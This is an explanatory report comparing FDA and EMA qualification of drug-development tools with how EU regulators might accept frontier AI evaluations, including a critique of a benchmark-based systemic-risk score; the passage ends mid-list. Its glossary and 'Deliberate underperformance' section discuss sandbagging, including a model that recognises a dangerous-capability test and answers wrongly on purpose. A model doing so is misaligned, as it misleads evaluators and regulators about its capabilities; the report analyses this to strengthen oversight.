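# Regulatory decisions for which frontier AI evaluations could be formally qualified

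## What it means to qualify a measuring tool for a decision

A regulator qualifies a measuring tool by publicly accepting it, in advance, as evidence for one stated kind of decision. The term comes from medicines regulation. Judging whether a new drug works often depends on a measurement, such as a blood test or a pathologist's score of a liver sample, so someone must first decide whether that measurement can be trusted. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both run schemes for making this decision once for many drugs.

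Frontier AI models, the most capable general models of their day, raise a similar problem. Companies and governments test these models' capabilities or behaviour with procedures called evaluations, and developers add safeguards or postpone releases partly because of the results. Yet outside testers have no uniform set of rules, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), so people can dispute a test's value again with every new model. A regulator could settle part of that argument by qualifying an evaluation, provided there is a decision about AI models specific enough to qualify it for.

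### How FDA qualifies a tool

Congress gave FDA's scheme its present legal basis in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 507 to the federal drug law. FDA had run a voluntary version for years before that. The section covers "drug development tools", which are methods, materials and measures that help people develop or review drugs. Most are biomarkers (measurable signs of processes in the body, such as an enzyme level) or clinical outcome assessments (measures of how a patient feels or functions), but FDA also qualifies some animal models of human disease.

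FDA's guidance *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020) defines a qualified tool as one that "can be relied upon to have a specific interpretation and application" in drug development and review. FDA qualifies a tool only for a specific context of use, which states exactly what the tool measures, on what, and for which decision people may rely on the result.

An applicant starts with a letter of intent, a short document that describes the tool, the need it would meet, the proposed context of use and the scientific reasons for thinking it would work. FDA aims to answer within three months. If it accepts the letter, the applicant submits a qualification plan, which lists the existing data, the gaps in them, and the studies and analyses that would fill the gaps. FDA aims to review the plan within six months and tells the applicant what further evidence it wants. The applicant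 then submits that evidence in a full qualification package, which contains study protocols and reports, statistical plans, the program files behind the main analyses and usually the data on each subject. FDA aims to review the package within ten months. Specialist reviewers examine each submission, and a committee of FDA scientists and senior medical officers decides. Applicants who fail at any stage may revise and try again.

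These targets add up to 19 months, but FDA starts counting only when it finds a submission complete, and it gives no timeline for that first check.

Once FDA has qualified a tool, anyone may use it within its context of use in any drug programme, according to FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process*. A drug company that relies on the tool does not have to prove again that it works, a benefit described in *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program*, a white paper from the US advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research. FDA publishes the context of use, its decision letters and its final reviews, so outsiders can see why it accepted the tool. FDA can withdraw or change a qualification when new information undermines it.

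The benefit is less automatic than the law implies. According to Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility*, the same white paper recommended that FDA oversee its review times more closely and ensure that its review divisions accept qualified biomarkers consistently. The second recommendation suggests that review divisions sometimes challenge biomarkers that have already been qualified.

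### A context of use, clause by clause

AIM-NASH is software from PathAI that scores images of liver biopsies. Trials of drugs for MASH, a fatty liver disease formerly called NASH, depend on four such scores: fat, inflammation, swollen liver cells ("ballooning"), and the stage of scarring (fibrosis), from 0 to 4. Pathologists often disagree about these scores. On 8 December, FDA (2025) announced that AIM-NASH was the first AI-based drug development tool it had qualified.

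EMA had accepted the same software in February of that year, and its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) gives the full context of use. The context of use specifies the quantity measured (the four scores), the material (biopsies from MASH trials) and the decisions the scores can inform. Drug companies may use the scores to choose patients for phase 2 and phase 3 trials (the middle and late stages of human testing) and to judge outcomes in trials that measure them by examining tissue. The software serves as "an aid to a single central pathologist", who checks that the sample is usable, looks for anything else of note in the tissue, and accepts or rejects each score. The laboratory must scan the slides with the Aperio AT2 scanner. The qualification does not cover using AIM-NASH to diagnose ordinary patients.

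PathAI first proposed looser wording, which described an "adjunctive tool" that helps "the pathologist". EMA's reviewers wanted the statement to specify the pathologist's identity and role in the trial, and they sent back their own text, which PathAI accepted, as PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* shows.

In the evidence behind the statement, two expert readers, with a third to break ties, set the reference scores for a set of biopsies. Individual pathologists working alone and AIM-NASH scored the same biopsies. EMA concluded that AIM-NASH matched the reference no worse than individual pathologists did on fat and scarring, and better on inflammation and ballooning, where pathologists disagree most. EMA's acceptance covers only the version of the software that PathAI froze before validation. A major change, such as a large batch of new training data, might require PathAI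 to apply again.

Other contexts of use restrict a tool differently. In *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), a letter to the non-profit Critical Path Institute, FDA accepted a blood enzyme called GLDH as a sign of liver damage for trial participants whose usual liver readings are high because of muscle injury. Trial staff must read GLDH alongside the standard liver tests, and FDA warns that nobody has studied it in patients who already have liver disease. Later users can therefore see the limits of the evidence in the published decision.

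Qualification can be very slow. PathAI sent its letter of intent in April 2020, was still sending FDA revised qualification plans in March 2023, and got its answer five years and seven months after the letter. An AI evaluation that spent that long in review might be too easy for newer models by the time the regulator listed it as qualified.

### Accepting a tool for one product only

A drug company does not need a qualified tool. It can instead persuade the FDA reviewers handling its application that a measure suits its trial. FDA's guidance states that such use is "not considered qualified", and the next company to use the measure has to make its own case. Duke University's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026) similarly distinguishes establishing a biomarker for many development programmes from improving the evidence within a single product's submission.

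The two routes are easy to confuse because both rely on a context of use. In 2025, FDA issued draft guidance for companies that use AI models to produce evidence about a drug. FDA asks each company to show that its model is credible for a particular context of use, but that demonstration applies only to the company's own submission, and FDA does not add the model to a public list for other companies to use.

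Current practice for frontier AI resembles the single-product route at best. A developer tests its new model, or lets outsiders test it, and somebody decides whether the result is good enough in that case. If a government tester found one developer's hacking test persuasive for one model, other developers would learn something about what persuades that tester, but they would have no right to rely on the same test.

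### Terms for testing AI models

Evaluations take many forms. In one, security specialists might spend a week trying to get a model to break into a practice network, then write up how far it got. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, such as two hundred virology questions with one point for each right answer.

Scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the best a model can do. A model that fails a programming task on a single request may solve it when testers let it run its code and try ten times. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, also lowers scores. The developer may arrange it, or the model may do it itself, for example by recognising a chemical-weapons test and picking wrong answers.

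Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second for 100 days give about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training compute is only an indirect measure of what the model can do.

A false negative wrongly clears a model. For example, a model might fail a hacking test because the testers gave it no tools, then break into real networks after release. A false positive wrongly flags a model. For example, a model that could not help anyone in a laboratory might score high on a biology benchmark because it saw the answers in training. Weak elicitation and sandbagging both make false negatives more likely. Medical tools have no close counterpart to sandbagging, since a liver biopsy does not change depending on who examines it.

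### Six questions for any candidate decision

Whether a decision about AI models could rest on a qualified evaluation depends on the answers to six questions.

1. Who decides, and under what power? FDA qualifies tools under section 507 and also approves the drugs, so it can promise that a result will count. A body that tests AI models but has no say over what happens to them can publish a sound method without being able to promise anything, which is why the choice of qualifying authority matters as much as the quality of the test.

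2. Which models does the decision cover? AIM-NASH covers biopsies from one disease in two phases of trial. AI models are harder to fence in, because a developer can wrap the same model in tools or run many copies of it together. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that each widening from model to system to groups of agents adds sources of variation to the result. A context of use would have to name the configuration as well as the model.

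3. What quantity does the test measure? The scores on a biopsy are close to the thing that doctors care about, and a panel of experts can supply a reference to check them against. The quantity of interest in a dangerous AI model is usually harm that has not happened, for example how much a model would help an amateur to make a pathogen. Testers measure something nearby, such as answers to virology questions, and then have to argue for the link.

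4. What threshold applies? A test can be accurate and still leave the decision open if nobody has fixed the score that matters. MASH trials have such lines, since many admit only patients at fibrosis stage 2 or 3. If the rule for AI models says only that risk must be "acceptable", the qualifying authority would have to choose the line itself or qualify the measurement and leave the line to others.

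5. What follows from the result? In a drug trial a score can decide whether a patient enters, and all the scores together can decide whether the drug succeeds. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* gives a striking case: WAYFIND, a phase 2 trial in patients with cirrhosis, missed its main goal when pathologists read the biopsies by hand and would have met it on AIM-NASH scores. That is a developer's claim about its own product, and it comes from a comparison made after the fact. Even so, it explains why companies care so much about which ruler the regulator accepts. AI developers would care too wherever a score brought new legal duties or delayed a release, and they would have a motive to favour the gentler test.

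6. What does each kind of error cost, and may the result stand alone? AIM-NASH makes the trade-off visible. Among biopsies that the expert panel placed at fibrosis stage 3, readings with the tool missed about 21 per cent, against 33 per cent for pathologists reading by hand. Among biopsies that the panel placed at other stages, readings with the tool wrongly put 23 per cent at stage 3, against 14 per cent by hand. (PathAI cautions that the panel is itself an imperfect standard.) Which pattern is better depends on whether it costs more to leave out a suitable patient or to admit an unsuitable one.

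Whether a decision can rest on one tool alone should depend on the harm an error would cause. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) adapts FDA's draft guidance on AI into a rule of thumb that a model needs more evidence the more a decision relies on it and the worse a wrong decision would be. In the paper's mildest example, a model predicts each patient's likely outcome from data collected before treatment, so that statisticians can adjust a randomised trial. A poor prediction makes the trial less precise, but the comparison between treated and untreated patients remains valid. EMA accepted a method of that kind in 2022. If a company instead replaces the untreated group with simulated patients, an error in the simulation directly affects the conclusion about the drug.

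An AI evaluation would carry little risk if it were used only to flag models for closer review, but much more if it were the sole basis for releasing a model. In that case, a false negative could do far more harm than a drug trial with unclear results.

### No frontier AI evaluation has this status yet

No regulator appears to have qualified an evaluation of frontier AI in this sense. The policy literature may contain a proposal to do so, modelled on FDA's approach, but none seems to have gained much notice. There are, however, some related ideas.

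*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) comes closest, since it discusses FDA's context-of-use framework alongside the EU's AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but gives little guidance on what that means in practice. The paper interprets this lack of detail as lawmakers recognizing that evaluation changes quickly and that detailed rules would soon be obsolete. The pace of change is also a serious objection to qualifying any evaluation. FDA's scheme partly addresses the objection, because qualification is voluntary, applicants can still use other tools, and a qualification can be withdrawn. It does not solve the problem of speed, as PathAI's five and a half years suggest.

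In *A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed what developers should disclose about their tests, beginning with chemical and biological benchmarks. An authority would want most of that information in a qualification package, so better reporting would help any future applicant. But a fully reported test may still be the wrong test for a decision, and a reporting standard does not settle which results a regulator should accept.

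Other proposals concern permission to release a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could in time authorise high-risk models on the basis of independent evaluations, and could demand more tests or safeguards when the results fall short. A qualified evaluation could inform that decision, but regulators would still have to decide which evaluations to trust.

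Few of the people who do the testing have that trust. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR it is "very difficult" to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. A context of use states where a result applies, so an applicant would need evidence that the result holds there. The law is slightly ahead of the science, because the AI Act already lets the European Commission add benchmarks to the criteria it uses to classify general-purpose models.

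## Designating a model as a systemic risk in the European Union

The Commission's power to add benchmarks comes from Article 51 of the AI Act, which determines which general-purpose AI models carry the EU's heaviest duties. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. In practice, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Providers (the companies that put such models on the EU market) must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model also poses "systemic risk", its provider must assess and reduce that risk, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

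Systemic risk means large-scale harm. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists dangers including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Designating a model as a systemic risk resembles the setting in which the FDA qualifies tools, because one public authority makes the decision under a statute and legal duties follow. If the Commission accepted a benchmark for this decision, it could also promise to take the result into account.

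### How a model enters the class

A model is classified as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the bar rises whenever the best models improve. *Article 51*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires these capabilities to be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

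So far the law sets only one numerical threshold for this designation. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example of training compute would exceed that threshold in under twelve days.

The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex XIII*. These include the model's size, its training data and compute, its reach among business users, and benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities. The Commission decides how much weight to give a benchmark result.

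The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must substantiate this argument, and if the Commission finds it too weak, the model is still classified as having systemic risk. When the Commission has designated a model by decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons.

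Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when changes in technology make this necessary. It does so through delegated acts, which are binding rules the Commission adopts under a power lawmakers have given it. Parliament and the member states' Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. The Commission could use such an act to add a benchmark and cut-off score to the law, alongside the compute threshold.

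### Compute is still the only working test

The Commission does not appear to have relied on a benchmark in any designation decision or delegated act. As of 27 July 2026, the consolidated text of Article 51 still contains the original compute figure and names no benchmark. The Commission also does not seem to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires.

Even the compute figure has proved hard to change. In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states that September on updating it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their firms, and experts including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In an internal note from early 2026, the Commission included the threshold review among the year's priorities but postponed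 work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission describes the figure as "currently under review" on its page about the obligations.

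The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises providers of general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists that such requests always come first and that investigations could follow (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

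One practical reason to want a benchmark is that outsiders can check it. The AI Office can run a public test on a released model, but it cannot easily recount the operations in a company's past training run. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil-society groups complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about both compute and evaluation results.

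### A basket of benchmarks

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) set out the most detailed plan for a benchmark test in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The Centre published it with five companion studies in October 2025 (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025).

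They prefer benchmarks because compute leaves out things that affect capability, such as the quality of the training data. They propose to give each model a set of existing tests, combine the results into one score and compare it with a reference model's score.

Each benchmark in the basket has to meet five conditions. Researchers must generally accept it, which a regulator could check by counting citations (more than 100, for instance) or by seeing whether companies use it to compare their best models. It must measure general ability or add a skill that the other tests miss. It must not be saturated, which here means that the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. Its questions must all be public, so that providers can test their own models. It must also take little money and time to run, with rough limits of $1,000 in fees and three days of one skilled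 person's work.

Some of these conditions conflict. A benchmark takes several years to gather citations, and models get better at it in the meantime. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had 5,561 citations in July 2025, the highest count the paper gives for any benchmark. The paper already considered it plausible that models had saturated it. Developers can also train on the answers to public questions. The paper suggests that a regulator could keep test sets hidden to catch this.

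They name six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, whose questions can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest tier of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval
- SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software, cut from 500 problems to 50 to save money
- a "lite" version of MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering

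SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test models as agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools. The worked example excludes both, so every number below comes from the other four.

### Three steps to a score

A regulator would waste money by running the whole basket on weak models, so the proposed procedure screens them out first. In step 1, the provider runs MMLU-Pro, and a model that scores below 65 per cent goes no further. In step 2, the provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum scores of 40 and 45 per cent respectively. In step 3, it runs the remaining tests and computes the overall score. The percentages are illustrative.

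The wording of step 2 is ambiguous, and an EMA reviewer would have sent it back. A model "lower than 40% and 45% respectively" might be one that misses either threshold or one that misses both. In the paper's own sample of 33 models, 11 reach step 3 if a single miss is enough to clear a model. If a model must miss both to be cleared, 13 models reach it, because Claude 3 Opus meets the GPQA-diamond threshold but not the mathematics one, and Llama 3.1 405B does the reverse.

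Principal component analysis combines the scores. Each model is treated as a point whose four coordinates are its benchmark scores. The method finds the direction in which the points spread out most, and a model's position along that direction is its combined score. This score is interpreted as general capability, since a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others.

The calculation has three parts. For each benchmark, they subtract the average of the 33 models' results and divide by a measure of their spread, so that a test with widely scattered results does not dominate. The analysis then yields a weight for each benchmark. Finally, they multiply each adjusted result by its weight and add up. Because the averages, spreads and weights stay fixed for any new model, the whole procedure reduces to one line, with results written as fractions between 0 and 1:

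Score = 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond − 5.25

A model with average results on all four benchmarks scores 0, and a perfect model would score 4.90. GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient only because the models' results on it differ least. After the adjustment for spread, each benchmark has about a quarter of the weight.

The single score captures only 69 per cent of the variation among the models, while three components together capture 93 per cent. In the earlier research that inspired the method, three components explained 97 per cent. The paper acknowledges that nobody has fully shown what the component behind the score means.

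Their threshold is the score of a reference model, and they chose OpenAI's GPT-4o for illustration. They write that the choice of reference is a matter of law and policy and belongs to the enforcement authority. The table gives seven of their 33 results.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 |
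| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.827 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.632 | 0.444 | 0.521 | 0.878 | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.658 |

Nine models, including GPT-4o itself, reach the threshold when GPT-4o is the reference. With OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference, only o1-preview and o3-mini would reach it.

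With the printed coefficients, the four products in GPT-4o's score are 1.786, 1.095, 1.911 and 1.436. They add up to about 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 leaves about 0.98. The table gives 0.993 because the printed coefficients are rounded. The discrepancy would be harmless in research, but the paper suggests that providers "can simply plug their numbers into the projection themselves". A provider that did so for GPT-4o would get a score just below the threshold that GPT-4o itself defines.

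### Models close to the line

The method was tested by disturbing the data and measuring how much the ranking of the 33 models changed. The measure was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 when they agree on every pair. Thirty-three models make 528 pairs, so each pair that swaps places lowers tau by about 0.004.

They first added random noise to every benchmark result. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, gave a tau of 0.966, which corresponds to nine swapped pairs. Doubling the noise lowered tau to 0.913. Dropping one benchmark gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and dropping two gave a tau between 0.80 and 0.88. When they removed 20 of the 33 models at random and recomputed the weights, tau averaged 0.98. They concluded that the approach is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", although an annex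 describes the same tests as preliminary and calls for more rigorous ones.

The tests support a narrower claim, that the overall ordering of models depends little on any one benchmark or on which models were included. But a regulator needs to know which side of the threshold each model falls on. Most of the 33 models are so far from the threshold that no plausible error would move them across it, and they keep tau high even if models near it are ranked wrongly. If GPT-4o and Mistral Large swapped places, tau would fall by only 0.004, but Mistral would acquire legal duties.

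If each benchmark result carries an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.025, the smallest noise level tested, the formula gives the score an error with a standard deviation of 0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²), or about 0.13. Mistral Large is only 0.051 below GPT-4o. If the threshold stays fixed and the errors follow a normal distribution, Mistral Large would rise above the threshold in roughly one rerun in three, and Qwen2.5-72B, which is now above it, would drop below it in roughly one in five.

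Even if the error were half of 0.025, Mistral Large would still have about a one-in-five chance of crossing the threshold. The error may be smaller than 0.025 because Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their noise levels as large, and their protocol averages three runs on most of the tests. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, each worth about 0.017 points, so four more correct answers would have put Mistral Large over the threshold.

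Independent errors are also less serious than shared ones, because they partly cancel. A badly chosen prompt or faulty test software may lower all four results together. If each result fell by 0.025, the score would fall by 0.25, enough to put GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B below the threshold by mistake.

The paper offers a simpler version that puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. The weights come either from a principal component analysis, which made them almost equal in the paper's example, or from the regulator's judgement. This version would be easier to explain to a court, but with equal weights it does not separate neighbouring models any better. GPT-4o, for example, averages 0.638 and Mistral Large 0.635.

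Any cut-off has models close to it, and regulators accept imperfect tools. EMA qualified AIM-NASH even though its readings missed about a fifth of stage 3 biopsies. A regulator could handle close cases by reviewing every model within two standard errors of the cut-off. On these data, those would be Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Pro, a manageable number. The paper does not propose such a review band, and a qualification package for the score would need one.

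### The model that ran out of tokens

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out long chains of thought before it answers. Its developer built it on DeepSeek-V3, which ranked fifth of the 33 models with a score of 1.827. R1 ranked 31st, with a score of −2.658. It repeatedly reached the output limit before submitting an answer, so the test software marked those attempts wrong.

Under the proposed screen, nobody would have calculated that score. R1 got 49.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, below the 65 per cent needed in step 1, so the screen would have cleared it after one benchmark. This false negative is due entirely to weak elicitation. The paper acknowledges that the test set-up was broken for R1 and that the table is only a proof of concept.

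Their instructions would not prevent a repeat, however. For the four question-and-answer tests, they specify step-by-step reasoning, no worked examples in the prompt, a fixed setting for randomness and a number of runs, but not the maximum length of an answer. They also suggest that a regulator could supply a ready-made software version of each test. A token limit set in that software would solve the problem, at least until a new kind of model needed a different limit.

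R1's row may not be the only faulty one. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, solved 80.5 per cent of the HumanEval problems but scored below 3 per cent on each of the other three tests, which suggests a similar fault. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3 per cent on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview, but at 8.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The 73.3 per cent could be a statistical estimate, since a few missing results were filled in that way. These rows helped to set the averages, spreads and weights in the formula.

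The robustness tests could not have revealed any of this. Adding a few points of random noise simulates small chance variation between runs, whereas R1's results were wrong by tens of points, all in the same direction. A qualifying authority would have to ask for different evidence, such as several independent teams following the written instructions and getting nearly the same score for each model tested, including models of a type that the instructions' writers had never seen.

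### Deliberate underperformance

R1 failed by accident, but a provider might make its model fail deliberately to avoid the systemic-risk duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider that a developer might train its model to do worse on the chosen benchmarks, or leave the model unchanged and test it badly.

Reputation is the proposal's main safeguard against deliberately low scores. Companies advertise with these same benchmarks, so a low result would make a model look poor to customers. The proposal would also forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores, and statistical analysis or whistleblowers are expected to expose cheating. If the regulator gets a much better result with the method the provider claims to have used, the regulator's figure would prevail.

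Reputation is a safeguard only if a company's public score has to match the one it submits to the regulator. Otherwise, the company could truthfully advertise a score obtained with generous settings and submit a lower one obtained with the official protocol. A rerun by the AI Office is a stronger safeguard, but it could also fail, because repeating the provider's method means repeating its token limit. The paper considers poor elicitation unlikely on question-and-answer tests because its instructions are so detailed, yet its own R1 results came from those tests.

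The paper concedes that providers could more easily weaken a model's results on the agent benchmarks, because those results depend on the software tools around the model. It recommends a basic set of three tools, for running system commands, running Python programs and editing code. It does not require the best possible set-up, because the method only has to compare models with each other. That is reasonable if a modest set-up holds every model back by a similar amount. This was not the case in the paper's sample, where one output limit removed most of R1's marks but did not affect GPT-4o.

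A model might also sandbag on its own initiative, and the proposal contains no measure aimed at this. Hidden test sets would help least of the proposed safeguards, because a model that detects it is being tested can underperform on questions it has never seen.

### Benchmarks that have worn out

The benchmarks in the basket have become outdated quickly, SWE-bench Verified most of all. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch now rates the benchmark as flawed. Faulty tests lower scores and exposure in training raises them, so a regulator could not correct for both by moving the threshold.

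If the proposed subset of 50 problems represented the full 500 fairly, about eight of its problems would have faulty tests. Scores on so few problems would also be imprecise. If a model solved half of them, its score would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, nearly three times the noise in the calculations above.

Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval was plausibly saturated by May 2025 and MMLU-Pro was close to saturation, though they expected MMLU-Pro to last a little longer under their plain testing conditions. MATH-level-5 seemed safe to them in February 2025, but o3-mini already scored 95.2 per cent on it in their table. GPQA-diamond had the most room left, with a best result of 71.7 per cent, but models have improved a great deal since.

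HumanEval was not saturated under the paper's formal definition, because the three best results in its data were 97.0, 95.1 and 93.9 per cent, and none was within a point of 100. The definition fails when the official key has wrong answers to some questions, since no model can then get near 100. Under the paper's approach, the regulator can lower the ceiling in such cases. It would need to know how many questions are faulty, and OpenAI's audit of one benchmark came well after companies had adopted it.

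Scores on a saturated benchmark can still be informative, but they no longer distinguish the best models from good ones, a distinction Article 3 requires.

### Six-month updates and slow approval

The paper recommends revising its basket of benchmarks every six months because the basket is expected to become outdated. The regulator would replace saturated benchmarks, raise the threshold to keep up with the most advanced models, and update the instructions for running the tests. Some models would then no longer meet the standard and would drop out of the class. If the Commission had designated one of these models by decision, its provider would have a new reason to ask for reassessment.

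The proposal's own example shows how short six months is. It used GPT-4o as the reference as of February 2025, but by July the authors considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. The Joint Research Centre published the study in October, eight months after the date of the example, when the reference would already have been due for an update.

FDA's target times for qualifying a tool add up to 19 months, or about three six-month update periods, and PathAI waited eleven periods. Europe's own procedure would also be hard to complete within six months. If every revision needed a delegated act, the period for objections alone would take three months, and an extension would use up the other three. The Commission has spent more than a year considering whether to change one compute figure.

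A regulator could avoid this by qualifying the rules for building the basket and letting the list of benchmarks change under those rules. The qualified document would fix the selection criteria, the method for combining results, the way to choose a reference model and the checks that each new version must pass. An expert group, which the paper already recommends, would handle the revisions. Lawyers would need to determine whether Article 51 allows the Commission to delegate that much. EMA took the opposite approach with AIM-NASH and accepted only a frozen version.

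Such an arrangement would need proof that successive versions agree. The obvious check is to run the old and new baskets on the same models and see whether each model falls on the same side of the threshold. The paper's experiments with missing benchmarks are a rough first attempt, with only moderately encouraging results. Removing both MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, the two benchmarks judged nearest to saturation, gave a tau of 0.80, the lowest for any pair of benchmarks, meaning that 53 pairs of models changed order.

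### What the score could decide

Hobbhahn and colleagues address only whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and leave open whether their method suits the legal classification. The standard for classification is higher. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Examination questions and short programming tasks are decent evidence of general capability, but nobody has shown that a score based on them predicts, for instance, hacking ability or loss of control.

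Still, an evaluation has to establish less for this decision than it would for most decisions about AI safety. Article 3 defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models, so a tester can observe the relevant quantity directly, without estimating how much harm a model might do. The statute leaves the threshold vague, but the Commission could settle it by naming a reference model.

How much error the Commission could tolerate depends on how it uses the score. If the score alone determined which models belong to the class, a few exam questions could settle whether a company must meet the systemic-risk duties. The score would be most dangerous as support for a provider's argument that its model does not belong in the class, because the provider gains from a low result and a failure like R1's would free a strong model from those duties. The AI Office would at least have to run the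 tests itself, with its own settings.

A safer use of evaluations is to find capable models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A high score would prompt the Commission to examine the model and decide whether to designate it under Annex XIII, which already lists benchmarks among its criteria. A false positive would take up some staff time. A false negative would leave the model outside the class, as it is today, and would do no further harm as long as nobody treated the low score as proof of safety. A provider that sandbagged the evaluation would only avoid this added scrutiny.

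A short context of use for that job could cover general-purpose language models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, tested at release with the current version of the basket, a stated output limit and stated tools. A score no more than two standard errors below the reference model's would justify opening a review, and a lower score would have no legal effect. The four-benchmark version could not be qualified for this use now because at least part of the basket is outdated. An updated version might be ready within one of the basket's update periods if the AI Office ran the tests on current models and published the results.

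## Accepting a model's risk under the EU code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risk, but it does not set how much risk may remain. Providers can show how they meet this requirement by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter gives a procedure for judging whether a model's risks are acceptable. Independent experts drafted the code, including Yoshua Bengio and Anka Reuel, who were chair and vice-chair of separate working groups for this chapter.

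Signing the code is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The provider decides whether to go ahead with a model, and the AI Office can challenge that decision. A qualified evaluation could help either of them, though the provider mostly needs evidence that the model is safe, while the AI Office mostly needs evidence that it is dangerous.

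### The provider's decision

A provider first writes a framework describing how it will assess and control risk. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

The framework divides each risk into tiers. A tier is a level of danger defined mainly by what a model can do, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The provider says which safeguards each tier calls for, and estimates when it will have a model above its highest tier so far. Tiers are compulsory for four risks:

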